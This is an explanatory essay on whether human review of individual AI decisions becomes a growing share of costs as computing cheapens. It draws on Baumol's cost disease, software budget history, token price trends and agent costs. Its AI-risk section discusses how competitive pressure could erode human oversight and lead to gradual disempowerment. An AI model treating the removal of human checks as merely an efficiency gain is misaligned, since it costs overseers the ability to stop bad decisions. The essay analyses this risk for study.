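# Human review's rising share of costs as AI decisions get cheaper, and whether competition removes it

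## What is the cost-share argument?

The cost-share argument is that as computing gets cheaper, competition will end human review of AI decisions that people now check. A person spends some number of minutes checking each decision, and those minutes cost about the same whatever the price of computing. As the machine's part of the work gets cheaper, the person's part makes up a growing share of the total cost. The economist William Baumol made an earlier version of this observation in the 1960s, about live performance and other services whose labour time does not shrink. According to the argument, competition will then drive out the firms that keep paying for review.

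Here, an automated decision is a choice that software makes and that takes effect unless somebody stops it. For example, an insurer's system approves a claim, a social network's filter removes a post, or a coding agent (an AI program that does multi-step programming work on its own) writes a change that a team merges into its product. In per-decision review, a person looks at one such decision, with enough evidence to judge it, and lets it stand, changes it or blocks it.

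The cost-share argument concerns human approvals and checks of single decisions, because the cost of this kind of oversight grows with every extra decision. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines "human in the loop" as an arrangement in which people review and approve a system's actions before the system carries them out. "Human oversight", which is sometimes confused with it, is broader. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system, which includes alarms and off switches as well as approvals.

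Software teams already face this problem. The developer Armin Ronacher wrote in February 2026 that once machines speed up the writing of code, human review of each proposed change "clearly turns into the bottleneck". Pi, an open-source project he describes, limits the number of changes to review by automatically closing any that don't come from someone the project trusts. He also considers having the machine review its own code as it writes, so that people see only code that has already passed the strictest machine check available.

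### What one decision costs

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce an output from an input. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a small unit of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Input tokens (what the model reads) and output tokens (what it writes) have separate prices. Customers are also charged for the reasoning tokens that some models generate before they answer, which count as output even though they don't appear in the answer.

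The machine cost of a decision, *a*, is the number of tokens of each kind times the price per token of that kind, added together. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model. At those prices, if a model reads a claim file of 100,000 tokens, roughly 75,000 words, and writes 30,000 tokens, most of them reasoning, the reading costs $0.80 and the writing $1.20, so *a* is $2.00. A file a tenth as long, with a tenth of the reasoning, costs $0.20. A 750-word form with a 225-word ruling costs $0.02.

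Machine cost can therefore fall because tokens get cheaper or because a decision needs fewer of them, and it can rise if models use more. On the previous model, Fable 5.1, the long claim file would have cost $2.50. Lower token prices and higher token use can also offset each other. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance had dropped dramatically, while the total cost of running standard tests on new models held steady or rose, which the paper attributes to larger models and longer reasoning.

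The review cost, *h*, is the cost of having a person check one decision. It equals the time the check takes multiplied by the reviewer's full hourly cost, including wages, benefits and overheads. A three-minute check at $40 an hour costs $2.00. The review rate, *r*, is the fraction of decisions that a person checks, so *r* = 0.1 means one in ten.

From these three quantities the rest follows. Every decision incurs *a*, and a fraction *r* of them also incurs *h*, so the average cost per decision is *a* + *rh*. The review cost share, *s*, is review's part of that total:

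*s* = *rh* / (*a* + *rh*)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by *rh* gives *s* = 1 / (1 + *a*/*rh*), so the share depends only on the ratio of *a* to *rh*. When the two are equal, review takes half the money. As *a* falls towards zero with *rh* unchanged, the share rises towards 100% for any review rate above zero. Checking one decision in ten instead of every decision delays the rise, because machine cost must fall ten times further to produce the same share.

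Two hypothetical firms buy the same model at the same price, but one checks every decision and the other checks none. The cost gap, the difference between their costs per decision, is *rh*. The cost ratio, the checking firm's cost divided by the other's, is 1 + *rh*/*a*. In the table, review stays at three minutes and $40 an hour while machine cost falls tenfold twice. The figures are round numbers chosen for illustration and don't describe an actual firm.

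| Machine cost (*a*) | Review cost (*h*) | Total cost with review | Review cost share (*s*) | Cost ratio | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 | 50% | 2 | $2.00 |
| $0.20 | $2.00 | $2.20 | 90.9% | 11 | $2.00 |
| $0.02 | $2.00 | $2.02 | 99.0% | 101 | $2.00 |

Between the top row and the bottom, costs fall by 99% for the firm without review but by just under half for the firm with review, whose cost per decision can never go below $2.00 however cheap computing becomes. Most of the reviewing firm's saving comes from the first tenfold fall in machine cost. The second saves it only 18 cents a decision.

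Sums of this form have started to appear in the technical literature. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, adds a running cost for each test, a reviewed fraction *r* times the cost of each review, and a one-off cost for experts to write the scoring rules and traps in advance. Without the one-off cost, the sum is *a* + *rh*.

*From Efficiency to Sufficiency* (2026) compares the costs of two hypothetical systems for marking essays. Including expected human review, the system with cheaper inference costs $0.110 per essay, while the one with more expensive inference costs $0.075 because it sends fewer essays to a person. The second system needs 8,000 human-scored essays for training, compared with 2,000 for the first. At $3.00 each, the extra essays add $18,000 up front, which the saving of 3.5 cents per essay repays after about 514,000 essays. Like the table's figures,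 these numbers are illustrative, and they leave out monitoring, validation and second opinions. The reasoning is still sound. When review makes up most of the cost, a buyer has good reason to spend more on computing if a better model lets people check less. The table holds the review rate fixed as machine cost falls, but the two can change together.

### The four steps

Laid out in full, the cost-share argument runs like this:

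1. The minutes that a person needs to check a decision stay fixed.
2. The machine cost of a decision keeps falling.
3. Rivals that skip review are cheaper than firms that review.
4. Only the rivals that skip review survive.

Rivals that skip human review produce decisions for less, because *a* is less than *a* + *rh* whenever *r* and *h* are above zero. This was as true in the first row of the table, when computing was expensive, as in the last, which is a slight problem for an argument about falling prices. The comparison also leaves out the refunds, lawsuits and lost customers that follow when nobody catches a mistake, since *a* and *h* cover only the cost of producing decisions.

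The argument depends on two assumptions, that review takes a fixed number of minutes and that machine cost keeps falling. If both hold, review's share of the cost approaches 100%, but measurement could show either to be wrong. The assumption about minutes is the less certain one, and it could be wrong in either direction. Better tools might let a reviewer reach the same judgement in thirty seconds. On the other hand, the work that people have to check is getting longer. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent generates plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than its user can meaningfully review them, and that the user may be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) observe in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which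 a person could verify in seconds. Three minutes is very little time to check a week of an agent's work.

The cost-share argument depends mostly on a claim about markets, that only firms without review survive. This claim requires customers who respond strongly to price. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales change when the price changes by 1%. A firm that raises its price by 1% loses about 2% of its sales if the elasticity is 2, and about 0.2% if it is 0.2. (Strictly, the number is negative because sales fall as price rises, but people often drop the sign.) The elasticity that matters here is the single firm's, not the whole market's. People may keep buying about as much car insurance when every insurer raises its prices, yet switch insurers when only theirs does.

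A high elasticity between firms requires buyers to see the reviewed and unreviewed services as the same. If they notice the difference and care about it, the reviewing firm is selling a different product and may be able to charge more for it. The saving from skipping review also has to lower the price enough for buyers to notice. A $2.00 gap is negligible on a $1,000 insurance policy but far exceeds the price of a decision sold individually for a few cents, so the gap and the ratio can point to different outcomes.

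Competition can remove review without driving any firm out of business, because managers who see a rival's higher margins can cut their own reviewers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase "race to the bottom" for the general pattern, in which competition pushes actors to reduce precautions, quality standards or oversight step by step.

Among published work, the paper by Catalini and colleagues comes closest to the whole cost-share argument. They compare the cost to automate, which falls exponentially, with the cost to verify, which stays high because verification takes human time. As the gap widens, they argue, deploying unverified systems becomes "privately rational" because the firm keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. They focus more on how much of the machines' output people can afford to verify at all than on verification's share of total cost. They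 think this outcome is avoidable, since a firm that can vouch for its results has something scarce to sell, and liability rules can make firms bear more of the risk they create.

Review could also make an agent less useful even if reviewers worked for free. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can undermine an agent's main attraction, its ability to operate by itself. A firm that bought an agent to settle claims overnight gets little from it if every claim waits for a reviewer to arrive in the morning.

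### Why people concerned with AI risk care

The cost-share argument is about budgets, but it interests people who study AI risk because reviewers who can reject AI decisions are one way people influence what AI systems do. If the argument is right, reviewers would lose that power without anyone deciding to take it away.

The best-known statement of the wider worry is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, whose conference version is titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It argues that incremental improvements in AI could be enough to cost humanity its influence, without the sudden loss of control found in most stories of AI catastrophe and without any system seeking power. Machines would become the more competitive choice in almost every social role, from economic labour and decision-making to art and companionship.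 The paper also argues that institutions have served human interests partly because they needed people to run them, and that each replacement slightly reduces that dependence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar scenario, "passive loss of control", in which society comes to rely so heavily on AI for its decisions that human control erodes.

Per-decision review is a small and unusually concrete case of this. Reviewers are employed so that a person can overrule the machine, and it is cheaper to do without them. The pressure to do so need not come from a market. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies the idea to public institutions, which have budgets and backlogs instead of competitors. It argues that institutions which see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will "rationally optimize it away". In that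 account, people would keep their votes and formal authority, but the decisions would be made elsewhere.

How much human control a firm loses by removing reviewers depends on what the reviewers were doing. The formula counts the minutes they are paid for, which is a poor measure of their influence. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, and they stress that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. A firm that dismisses a reviewer who was approving everything saves $2.00 a decision and loses little human control. It loses more if the reviewer sometimes refused, or noticed patterns of bad decisions and could get the system changed.

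People also disagree about how strong competitive pressure is. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the 2025 paper, accepts that this pressure could make misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend) much harder to handle, and that a very small group might end up with power. But it doubts that everyone would lose control if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, because the owners would have selfish reasons to keep control. It calls for concrete thinking about how strong the selection pressure is compared with those reasons. That is very hard to do for civilisation as a whole, but we can at least begin with a single reviewed decision, where dropping the reviewer directly saves *h*, or $2.00 in the running example.

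## Has a human share of a cheapening process grown like this before?

It has, in teaching and live music. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) gives a model of why schools, theatres and city governments kept needing more money however well they were run. Someone who buys an air conditioner "neither knows nor cares how much labor went into it", so the manufacturer can freely cut the hours. In teaching and live performance, people pay for the labour itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour across its five players, and critics would object if the players tried to use less. Productivity therefore rises steadily in manufacturing but only occasionally in these services. Baumol admits that the difference is one of degree, since a jet saves time for a professor who flies across the country to lecture.

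### Two sectors and one wage

In the model, labour productivity in sector one never changes, while in sector two it grows at a constant compound rate *g*. Let *G* stand for *e*^(*gt*), the factor by which sector two's productivity has grown after *t* years. If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the numbers of workers, the two outputs are:

*Y*₁ = *mL*₁

*Y*₂ = *nL*₂*G*

Here *m* and *n* are constants. Baumol uses the letters *a*, *b* and *r*, but two of those already stand for machine cost and the review rate. He counts only labour costs. Because workers can change jobs, both sectors pay the same wage, and he assumes that wage rises at the same rate as sector two's productivity, from *W* at the start to *WG*.

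Unit cost is the wage bill divided by output. In sector one it is *WG*/*m*, which rises without limit. In sector two wages and productivity grow at the same rate, so unit cost stays at *W*/*n*. This is Baumol's Proposition 1. The ratio of the two costs is *nG*/*m*, which doesn't depend on the wage, so the stagnant sector gets relatively more expensive whatever happens to wages. The model can therefore apply to review even if reviewers' pay doesn't rise. The quintet's cost goes up because musicians' wages keep pace with factory wages, whereas a reviewer at a steady $40 an hour gets relatively more expensive because computing gets cheaper.

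How much of the more expensive product is made depends on demand for it. Baumol first assumes that the price elasticity of demand is one for both products and that prices follow costs. Buyers then always divide their spending between the two in the same proportion, so the ratio of workers, *L*₁/*L*₂, stays at a constant *A*. The ratio of the stagnant sector's output to the other sector's is *mA*/(*nG*), which shrinks towards zero as *G* grows. In Proposition 2, Baumol generalises from this case that, unless demand for the stagnant sector's output is highly inelastic, that output tends "to decline and perhaps, ultimately, to vanish".

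Proposition 3 starts from the same costs and supposes that people go on buying the two products in the same ratio. A government subsidy could bring this about, as could demand that hardly responds to price or that grows strongly with income. A fixed output ratio means that *L*₁/(*L*₂*G*) equals a constant, *K*. With a total workforce of *L*, the stagnant sector then employs

*L*₁ = *L* × *KG* / (1 + *KG*)

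and as *G* grows this approaches *L*. Almost everybody ends up working in the sector whose productivity never improved.

Baumol concluded from this, in his fourth proposition, that the whole economy's growth rate must sink towards zero. Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, confirmed his account of where workers go but found his conclusion about growth too pessimistic. Once they added capital, which Baumol had left out for simplicity, growth stayed above a positive floor.

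### Review as the stagnant sector

If sector one produces checks and sector two produces machine decisions, the output ratio *Y*₁/*Y*₂ is the review rate. The cost-share argument is then Proposition 2 applied to review. Checks become more expensive relative to decisions, buyers won't keep buying them in the old proportion, and the review rate goes to zero. In Proposition 3, prices are the same, but every decision still gets its check and nearly all the money goes to reviewers.

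The invented firm in the table has $4 million a year to spend, and each check costs $2.00. In the middle columns it always spends half on computing and half on review, as in Proposition 2. In the last column it checks every decision, as in Proposition 3.

| Machine cost per decision | Decisions, half the budget on review | Checks, half the budget on review | Review rate | Decisions, if people check all of them |
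|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 1 million | 1 million | 100% | 1 million |
| $0.20 | 10 million | 1 million | 10% | 1.82 million |
| $0.02 | 100 million | 1 million | 1% | 1.98 million |

The firm in the middle columns buys a million checks a year throughout, or 50,000 hours of work, so it never lays off a reviewer. Baumol's algebra gives the same result. If *L*₁/*L*₂ and the total workforce stay constant, the stagnant sector's output doesn't fall, though it becomes negligible relative to everything else. Review disappears outright, as the cost-share argument predicts, only if buyers respond to price more strongly than in the case Baumol worked through. A constant number of checks is less reassuring than it sounds, because in the bottom row 99 million decisions take effect without anyone having looked at them.

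The firm in the last column has a person review every decision, so it can never make more than two million decisions a year on this budget, however cheap computing becomes. A rival without reviewers makes 200 million.

Baumol gave examples of both outcomes. Retailing and higher education kept their customers and absorbed a growing share of income, in education's case because families thought a degree was necessary for a good job. Fine pottery and made-to-measure clothes became small luxury markets, and large houses that needed many servants almost disappeared. Other activities survived outside the market, with donors supporting theatres and taxpayers funding city services. Baumol also worried that some activities would continue in a worse form as amateurs replaced professionals. Human review could also get worse if a firm kept the reviewer's post but let the three minutes shrink to a glance.

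For the American economy as a whole, Proposition 3 fits better. Baumol (1985), in *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, reported that services had not increased their share of the country's output. The number of graduates, concerts and tons of rubbish collected had, if anything, fallen slightly relative to the number of watches, shoes and shovels. But services had taken a growing share of the country's working time. People evidently still wanted lessons and concerts in roughly the old proportion, and paid what that cost. This doesn't show whether they would do the same for human checks on insurance claims.

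### When one product needs both inputs

A reviewed decision is a single product with one cheap input and one expensive one, whereas Baumol's two sectors sell separate products. Baumol, Blackman and Wolff (1985), in *Unbalanced Growth Revisited*, called this "asymptotic stagnancy". Television is a standard case. An hour of new drama needs an hour of transmission, which electronics keeps making cheaper, and it also needs writers and actors, who work much as they do on a stage. In the early years the total cost falls because transmission is a large part of it. Later the actors account for most of the cost, and the cost of television starts to behave like that of theatre. Asymptosis' *Asymptotically Stagnant Activities*, a blog post on the article, quotes its description of the part that gets cheaper as "innovating itself out of its cost-dominating position".

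Checking every decision has the same structure, so the second tenfold fall in machine cost saved the reviewing firm very little. After that, the price of a reviewed decision depends almost entirely on reviewers' pay.

Computer engineers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made his argument in the same year as Baumol. If a fraction *p* of a job can run *n* times faster and the rest can't speed up, the whole job runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*) times faster. With *p* at one half and *n* at 100, the job runs 1.98 times faster, the same ratio as $4.00 to $2.02. Even if the first half took no time, the job would run only twice as fast. But Amdahl's law doesn't account for buyers' choices. A program without its slow part would give no answer, whereas a firm that leaves out review still gets a decision.

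### What happened to software

Baumol thought that computing was developing the cost disease too. In the 1985 chapter he wrote that hardware had become so cheap that programming and other "handicraft" work were taking over computing budgets. By some estimates, that work rose from perhaps 20% of the total at the start of the 1970s to about 80% at the end. The published version of the chapter credits these figures to his article with Blackman and Wolff. He expected the price of computation to rise relative to the price of manufactured goods from then on, as the price of violin recitals had.

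The 20% looks doubtful. Armerding (1968), writing for the RAND Corporation, already described software's cost as approaching hardware's and perhaps exceeding it. In 1973 the software engineer Barry Boehm published the best-known chart of the period, in which software's share rises along an S-shaped curve to 90% by 1985. The Shape of Code's *Hardware/Software cost ratio folklore* (2023) fits an equation to that curve, which gives software a share of about 69% in 1970. These accounts can't all describe the same budgets.

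Boehm's curve covers command-and-control systems that contractors built specially for the US Air Force, and everything after 1973 is extrapolation, as The Shape of Code's *Cost ratio for bespoke hardware+software* (2019) points out. In 1982 Harvey Cragon compared the curve with several large families of commercial computers and found that their split between hardware and software costs was still about where Boehm had put it in the early 1970s. A year later Werner Frank, whose own 1968 article may have supplied the curve's early points, called the idea "Myth No. 1" and reproduced fifteen charts from articles that had presented the forecast as fact.

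*An Economic Analysis of Information Systems Budgets* (Gurbaxani, Kraemer and Vitalari, 1996) gives firmer figures. It reports earlier work by Gurbaxani and Haim Mendelson, which found that information systems spending across all US corporations grew exponentially from 1976 to 1984 while the ratio of hardware to software spending stayed constant. Those years include the second half of the decade in which Baumol's estimates have the handicraft share quadrupling. The 1996 paper also includes a survey of 43 large companies' 1990 budgets, in which hardware took 29% on average, staff 38% and purchased software 7%. The sample is small and a single year can't establish a trend, but if staff and machines were like actors and transmitters, one would expect decades of collapsing hardware prices to have tilted the budget much further toward staff.

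Software didn't decline as stately homes did, either. The yearly revenue of American software firms grew from under $0.5 billion in 1970 to about $2 billion in 1979 and $25 billion in 1985, according to Campbell-Kelly's *Development and Structure of the International Software Industry, 1950-1990* (1995).

### Why the share stayed flat

Whether an input's share of costs rises as it becomes relatively more expensive depends on how easily producers can replace it with the cheaper one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs, for the same output, when their relative price changes by 1%. If labour becomes *P* times as expensive relative to machines, producers divide the amount of labour they use per unit of machine input by *P*^σ. Each unit of that labour costs *P* times as much in relative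 terms, so the ratio of spending on labour to spending on machines is multiplied by *P*^(1 − σ). Labour's share of costs therefore rises if σ is below one, stays the same if σ is one, and falls if σ is above one.

This illustration starts with half the money going to each input and makes review a hundred times dearer relative to computing, as in the running example:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Reviewer time per unit of computing | Review's share of the cost |
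|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 1/10 of before | 90.9% |
| 1 | 1/100 of before | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 1/1,000 of before | 9.1% |
| 2 | 1/10,000 of before | 1.0% |

The first row covers both the cost-share argument's fixed three minutes and Baumol's television studio. Gurbaxani and Mendelson needed an elasticity of one to explain constant shares. Ngai and Pissarides derive a similar rule for consumers choosing between finished products, with a separate elasticity for how readily they swap one product for another. Workers move towards slow-growing sectors when that elasticity is below one and towards fast-growing ones when it is above one. American industry data from 1977 to 2001 fit a value below one.

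Computing departments could replace labour with machines in many ways. Gurbaxani and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which cutting a computer's response time from two seconds to a quarter of a second doubled programmers' output. Larger memories meant that programmers no longer had to spend weeks fitting code into small ones, and automated tools let some data centres run unattended. Cheap hardware also made new projects worth starting, and these needed programmers, so staff numbers could grow even as each project used more computing and less labour.

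Industry-level evidence of substitution may not apply to review within a firm. Gurbaxani and colleagues cite a 1956 result by the economist Hendrik Houthakker, who proved that an industry can appear to substitute between inputs with an elasticity of one even when no firm in it can substitute at all. This happens because firms whose mix of inputs suits the new prices expand. Review could follow the same pattern. Every insurer might still need its three minutes of review per claim, while machine decisions multiply mainly in places where nobody ever checked them. Human review would then shrink relative to computing in economy-wide figures, even though no firm had dropped a check.

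In later data, the staff share falls. Mithas, Han and Krishnan, in *On the Economies of Scale and Budget Allocations in Information Technology Services*, followed 378 large US firms between 1999 and 2003 and found that spending on staff fell relative to spending on hardware, as it would with an elasticity above one. The evidence is strong for 2002 and weaker for the other years. Firms were also outsourcing work and buying ready-made packages in this period, and staff spending covered only their own employees, so some of the human labour may have moved to another line of the budget.

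### Copies

The other reason programming didn't take over computing budgets is that a program needs to be written only once. In the 1950s most large programs had a single customer. The American air defence system SAGE needed about a million lines of code, and its main software contractor had 700 programmers working on it when the whole country had an estimated 1,200. From the 1960s, firms began to sell the same program to many customers, and from the late 1970s personal computers multiplied the number of copies again. According to The Shape of Code, software's share of the cost can shrink dramatically when it is spread over enough installations. Software dominates the cost when a program is one of a kind, which is why an Air Force chart misled people about everybody else's costs. One-off programming still survived, and by the early 1990s, according to Campbell-Kelly, contract programming,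 packaged software for large computers and personal-computer software had roughly equal revenue.

Checking one claim, by contrast, does nothing for the next. Firms can only spread the cost of human work that they do once for many decisions, such as writing the rules a system must follow or testing a model before it goes into use. If AI follows the path of software, firms will spend more on this work, but its cost per decision will still be tiny. People would keep a good deal of influence over what the system generally does but lose the chance to stop a particular bad decision.

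### Two elasticities

The cost-share argument and Catalini and colleagues' "verification cost disease", a term adapted from Baumol, both depend on the cost of human checking continuing to grow relative to other costs. This requires a low elasticity of substitution inside the firm, meaning that computing is a poor replacement for reviewers' time. For competition to remove review, the elasticity of substitution among buyers must also be high. Review would have to resemble Baumol's quintet for producers, who cannot readily reduce the labor involved, and his air conditioner for buyers, who do not care how much labor went into it.

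The two can go together, since a customer may have no idea whether a person looked at a claim, however long a proper look takes. But this case is narrower than the rising percentage suggests. Where customers do care, the outcome is closer to higher education, and review remains but is expensive. Where computing can replace the reviewer's minutes, review's share of the cost never rises, so anyone watching only the budget would see nothing wrong. In the illustration above, when the elasticity is 2, review takes 1% of the cost and human attention per unit of computing has fallen ten-thousandfold.

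## Is the machine's cost per decision actually falling?

The machine's cost per decision is falling fast for decisions that stay the same from year to year, but rising for many of the longer tasks that companies now give to agents. Prices per token have dropped steeply since 2023, but token use has climbed, and which change is larger depends on the decision.

### Price per token

The research institute Epoch AI measured the price of a fixed level of performance on six benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, it took the scores of well-known models, found later models that matched those scores for less money, and fitted a trend to their prices. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at its release in March 2023 and answered 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly. In December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 answered 53% of them correctly at $0.12 per million tokens. The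 trend through these two models and the four between them shows prices falling 40-fold per year. OpenAI also gives 40-fold per year as a reasonable estimate of the fall in the cost of a given level of intelligence.

Across all the milestones, the rate of price decline ranges from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The 900-fold figure is extrapolated from seven months and four models. GPT-4o set a higher score on the same science questions in May 2024, and by December the fitted price of matching it had fallen from $11.09 to $0.21. That 53-fold drop becomes nearly 900-fold when extended to a full year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest drops all came in the latest year of its data, which end in February 2025, and may not persist. The same data also show, without a fitted trend, that by February 2025 buyers could match GPT-4's score on five of the six benchmarks for between $0.07 and $0.18 per million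 tokens, 200 to 500 times less than GPT-4 had cost.

An insurer can't assume that it would save as much. A small model that matches GPT-4 on science questions may be worse at reading claims, and a cheap model saves less if it writes longer answers. *The Price of Progress* accounts for answer length by comparing the cost of running a whole benchmark. It measured the fall on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and some from competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the paper looked only at open models, which any company can host and sell, and then divided out the decline in hardware prices.

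*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a newer paper, gives much slower rates because it tracks prices within fixed price tiers. It uses 62 milestone prices from 2020 to 2026. Economy models, below $0.50 per million input tokens, halved in price every 1.10 years, and mid-tier models, up to $5, every 1.55 years. Flagship models showed no clear trend. The fitted curves explain only 19% of the price variation among economy models and 31% among mid-tier models. Sorting by price also hides part of the fall, because a model that gets cheap enough moves to another tier. The tier rates better match the experience of a buyer who stays in one price class and gets a better model each year for a little less money.

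When Du holds quality constant instead, the cost falls by 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025, or about sixfold a year, a little below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Most of the gain came early. Du's productivity index, which tracks how much quality a given sum buys, rose about fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5% over the following year.

In the running example, machine cost has to fall a hundredfold, from $2.00 to $0.02, for review to go from half the cost to 99% of it. The table shows how long that would take if each rate continued and the number of tokens per decision stayed the same.

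| What the buyer holds fixed | Fall in price per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's score on science questions | 40-fold | 1.2 years |
| The slowest of Epoch AI's milestones | 9-fold | 2.1 years |
| Equal quality, 2023 to 2025 | about 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Economy price class | 1.9-fold | 7.3 years |
| Middle price class | 1.6-fold | 10.3 years |

A firm that always buys the best available model would wait even longer. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token than its predecessor, and at that rate a hundredfold fall would take about twenty releases. Models that reason before answering have also cost more per token, on average 31.5 times as much as other models by Du's count. That average is shaky because it covers only four quarters, in which the price of reasoning models ranged from 83 times that of other models to half of it. The low came in early 2025,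 when the Chinese company DeepSeek sold its reasoning model for $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du concludes that the premium came from market power rather than any inherent cost of reasoning, in which case competition could remove it.

### Tokens per decision

The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the number of tokens leading models generate per task grew about 100,000-fold over the seven years to late 2025. The models themselves grew 4,000-fold, so each token takes more computation to produce.

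OpenAI reports that the median member of its research department produced 56 times more output tokens in June 2026 than in November 2025. The increase was 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. These figures are per person, so they reflect both longer tasks and more tasks, and only longer tasks raise the cost of a decision. But prices would have had to fall at least 13-fold in those seven months to keep token spending per person flat in any of these departments, which is faster than most of the rates above.

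The illustrative figures in the next table start from the middle row of the running example, where the machine costs $0.20 per decision and the human check costs $2.00. The price per token then falls tenfold, while the number of tokens per decision grows by different amounts.

| Price per token | Tokens per decision | Machine cost | Review cost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | $0.20 | 90.9% |
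| 10 times lower | unchanged | $0.02 | 99.0% |
| 10 times lower | 10 times more | $0.20 | 90.9% |
| 10 times lower | 20 times more | $0.40 | 83.3% |
| 10 times lower | 100 times more | $2.00 | 50.0% |

If a decision uses 20 times as many tokens, its machine cost doubles even after a 90% fall in the price per token, and human review's share of the total shrinks. The tokens used for a single decision could plausibly rise about a hundredfold, for example if an insurer that used to give the model a one-page form now gives it the whole claim file and asks it to reason at length.

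### What an agent costs per hour of work

Ord examines whether AI agents are becoming too expensive to use. He uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord divided the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the length of that horizon to get an hourly rate he could compare with an engineer's.

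Ord could not use METR's total spending on each model, because METR keeps running a model until it stops improving and often well beyond that. Ord instead used a chart that METR published with its results for GPT-5, which plots the time horizon each model reaches at each level of spending. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line. The cheapest such line that touches a model's curve gives the model's best hourly rate. Ord also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more extends the time horizon by only 1%.

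The engineer in the chart costs $120 an hour. At their best rates, the models cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 (OpenAI's o3). Rates are much higher near the limit of what each model can do. Grok 4 reaches $13, GPT-5 rises from $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reaches $350. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but notes that the chart covers few models, that he didn't plot cost against release date, and that METR had estimated prices for some OpenAI models from the price of an older, more expensive model.

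A critic analyzed METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. The critic estimated each run's cost from its token count and the model's market price, then divided that by what a person would cost for the same task. For successful runs on tasks close to each model's time horizon, the median ratio was roughly 3% for current frontier models, and it had not risen from one generation to the next. Capping spending on each task at a quarter of human cost, or even a thirty-second, barely slowed progress, and the length of task that models could complete within the cap still doubled about every three months.

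The critic's explanation for the disagreement is persuasive. On Ord's chart, a model's horizon at a given budget depends partly on whether it can finish tasks much longer than the horizon. The budget therefore has to cover those long tasks, but Ord divides it by the shorter horizon to get an hourly cost. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The critic estimates that Ord's method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, and errors that uneven could produce a false trend.

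The 3% figure is also biased, because it counts only successful runs, and models probably succeed most on cheaper tasks. The critic checked this by adding the failed runs, which raised costs for OpenAI's early reasoning models and changed little for most others. The bias could hide a rising trend only if it grew from one model to the next. So the evidence favours a steady ratio of machine cost to human cost, though its level is less certain.

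Ord and the critic agree that the cost per task has gone up, which is the point that matters most for human review. The critic attributes the increase to longer tasks. Suppose the machine costs 3% of what a person would charge for the same work, and review takes a fraction *c* of the time the work would take a person, at the same wage. Review's share of the cost is then *c* / (*c* + 0.03), regardless of the task's length.

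An hour of work costs $1.20 by machine, and a three-minute check by a reviewer paid $40 an hour costs $2.00, so review is 62.5% of the total. Eight hours of work cost $9.60 by machine and $16.00 to check at the same pace, so the share stays the same. If the reviewer spends only three minutes on all eight hours, the share falls to 17% because the check has become superficial. As tasks get longer, a falling review share can mean that people are checking less carefully.

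An agent's running costs include more than tokens. METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on computing for the agents' experiments. METR also compared the agents with human contributors, who needed about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, for each 1% improvement. Agents did better than people on small budgets but fell behind at somewhere between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. The apparent gains from the two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR reran their final programs. On problems like this one, more spending brings steadily smaller returns, and somebody still has to check the result.

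### What OpenAI spends per researcher

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the clearest picture of what heavy use costs. By mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the person at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The October median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), which reports on a follow-up that OpenAI released in November. The median therefore doubled about twice in two months, which fits Luke Emberson's analysis in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI values this use at the list prices it charges customers, which probably exceed its own computing costs.

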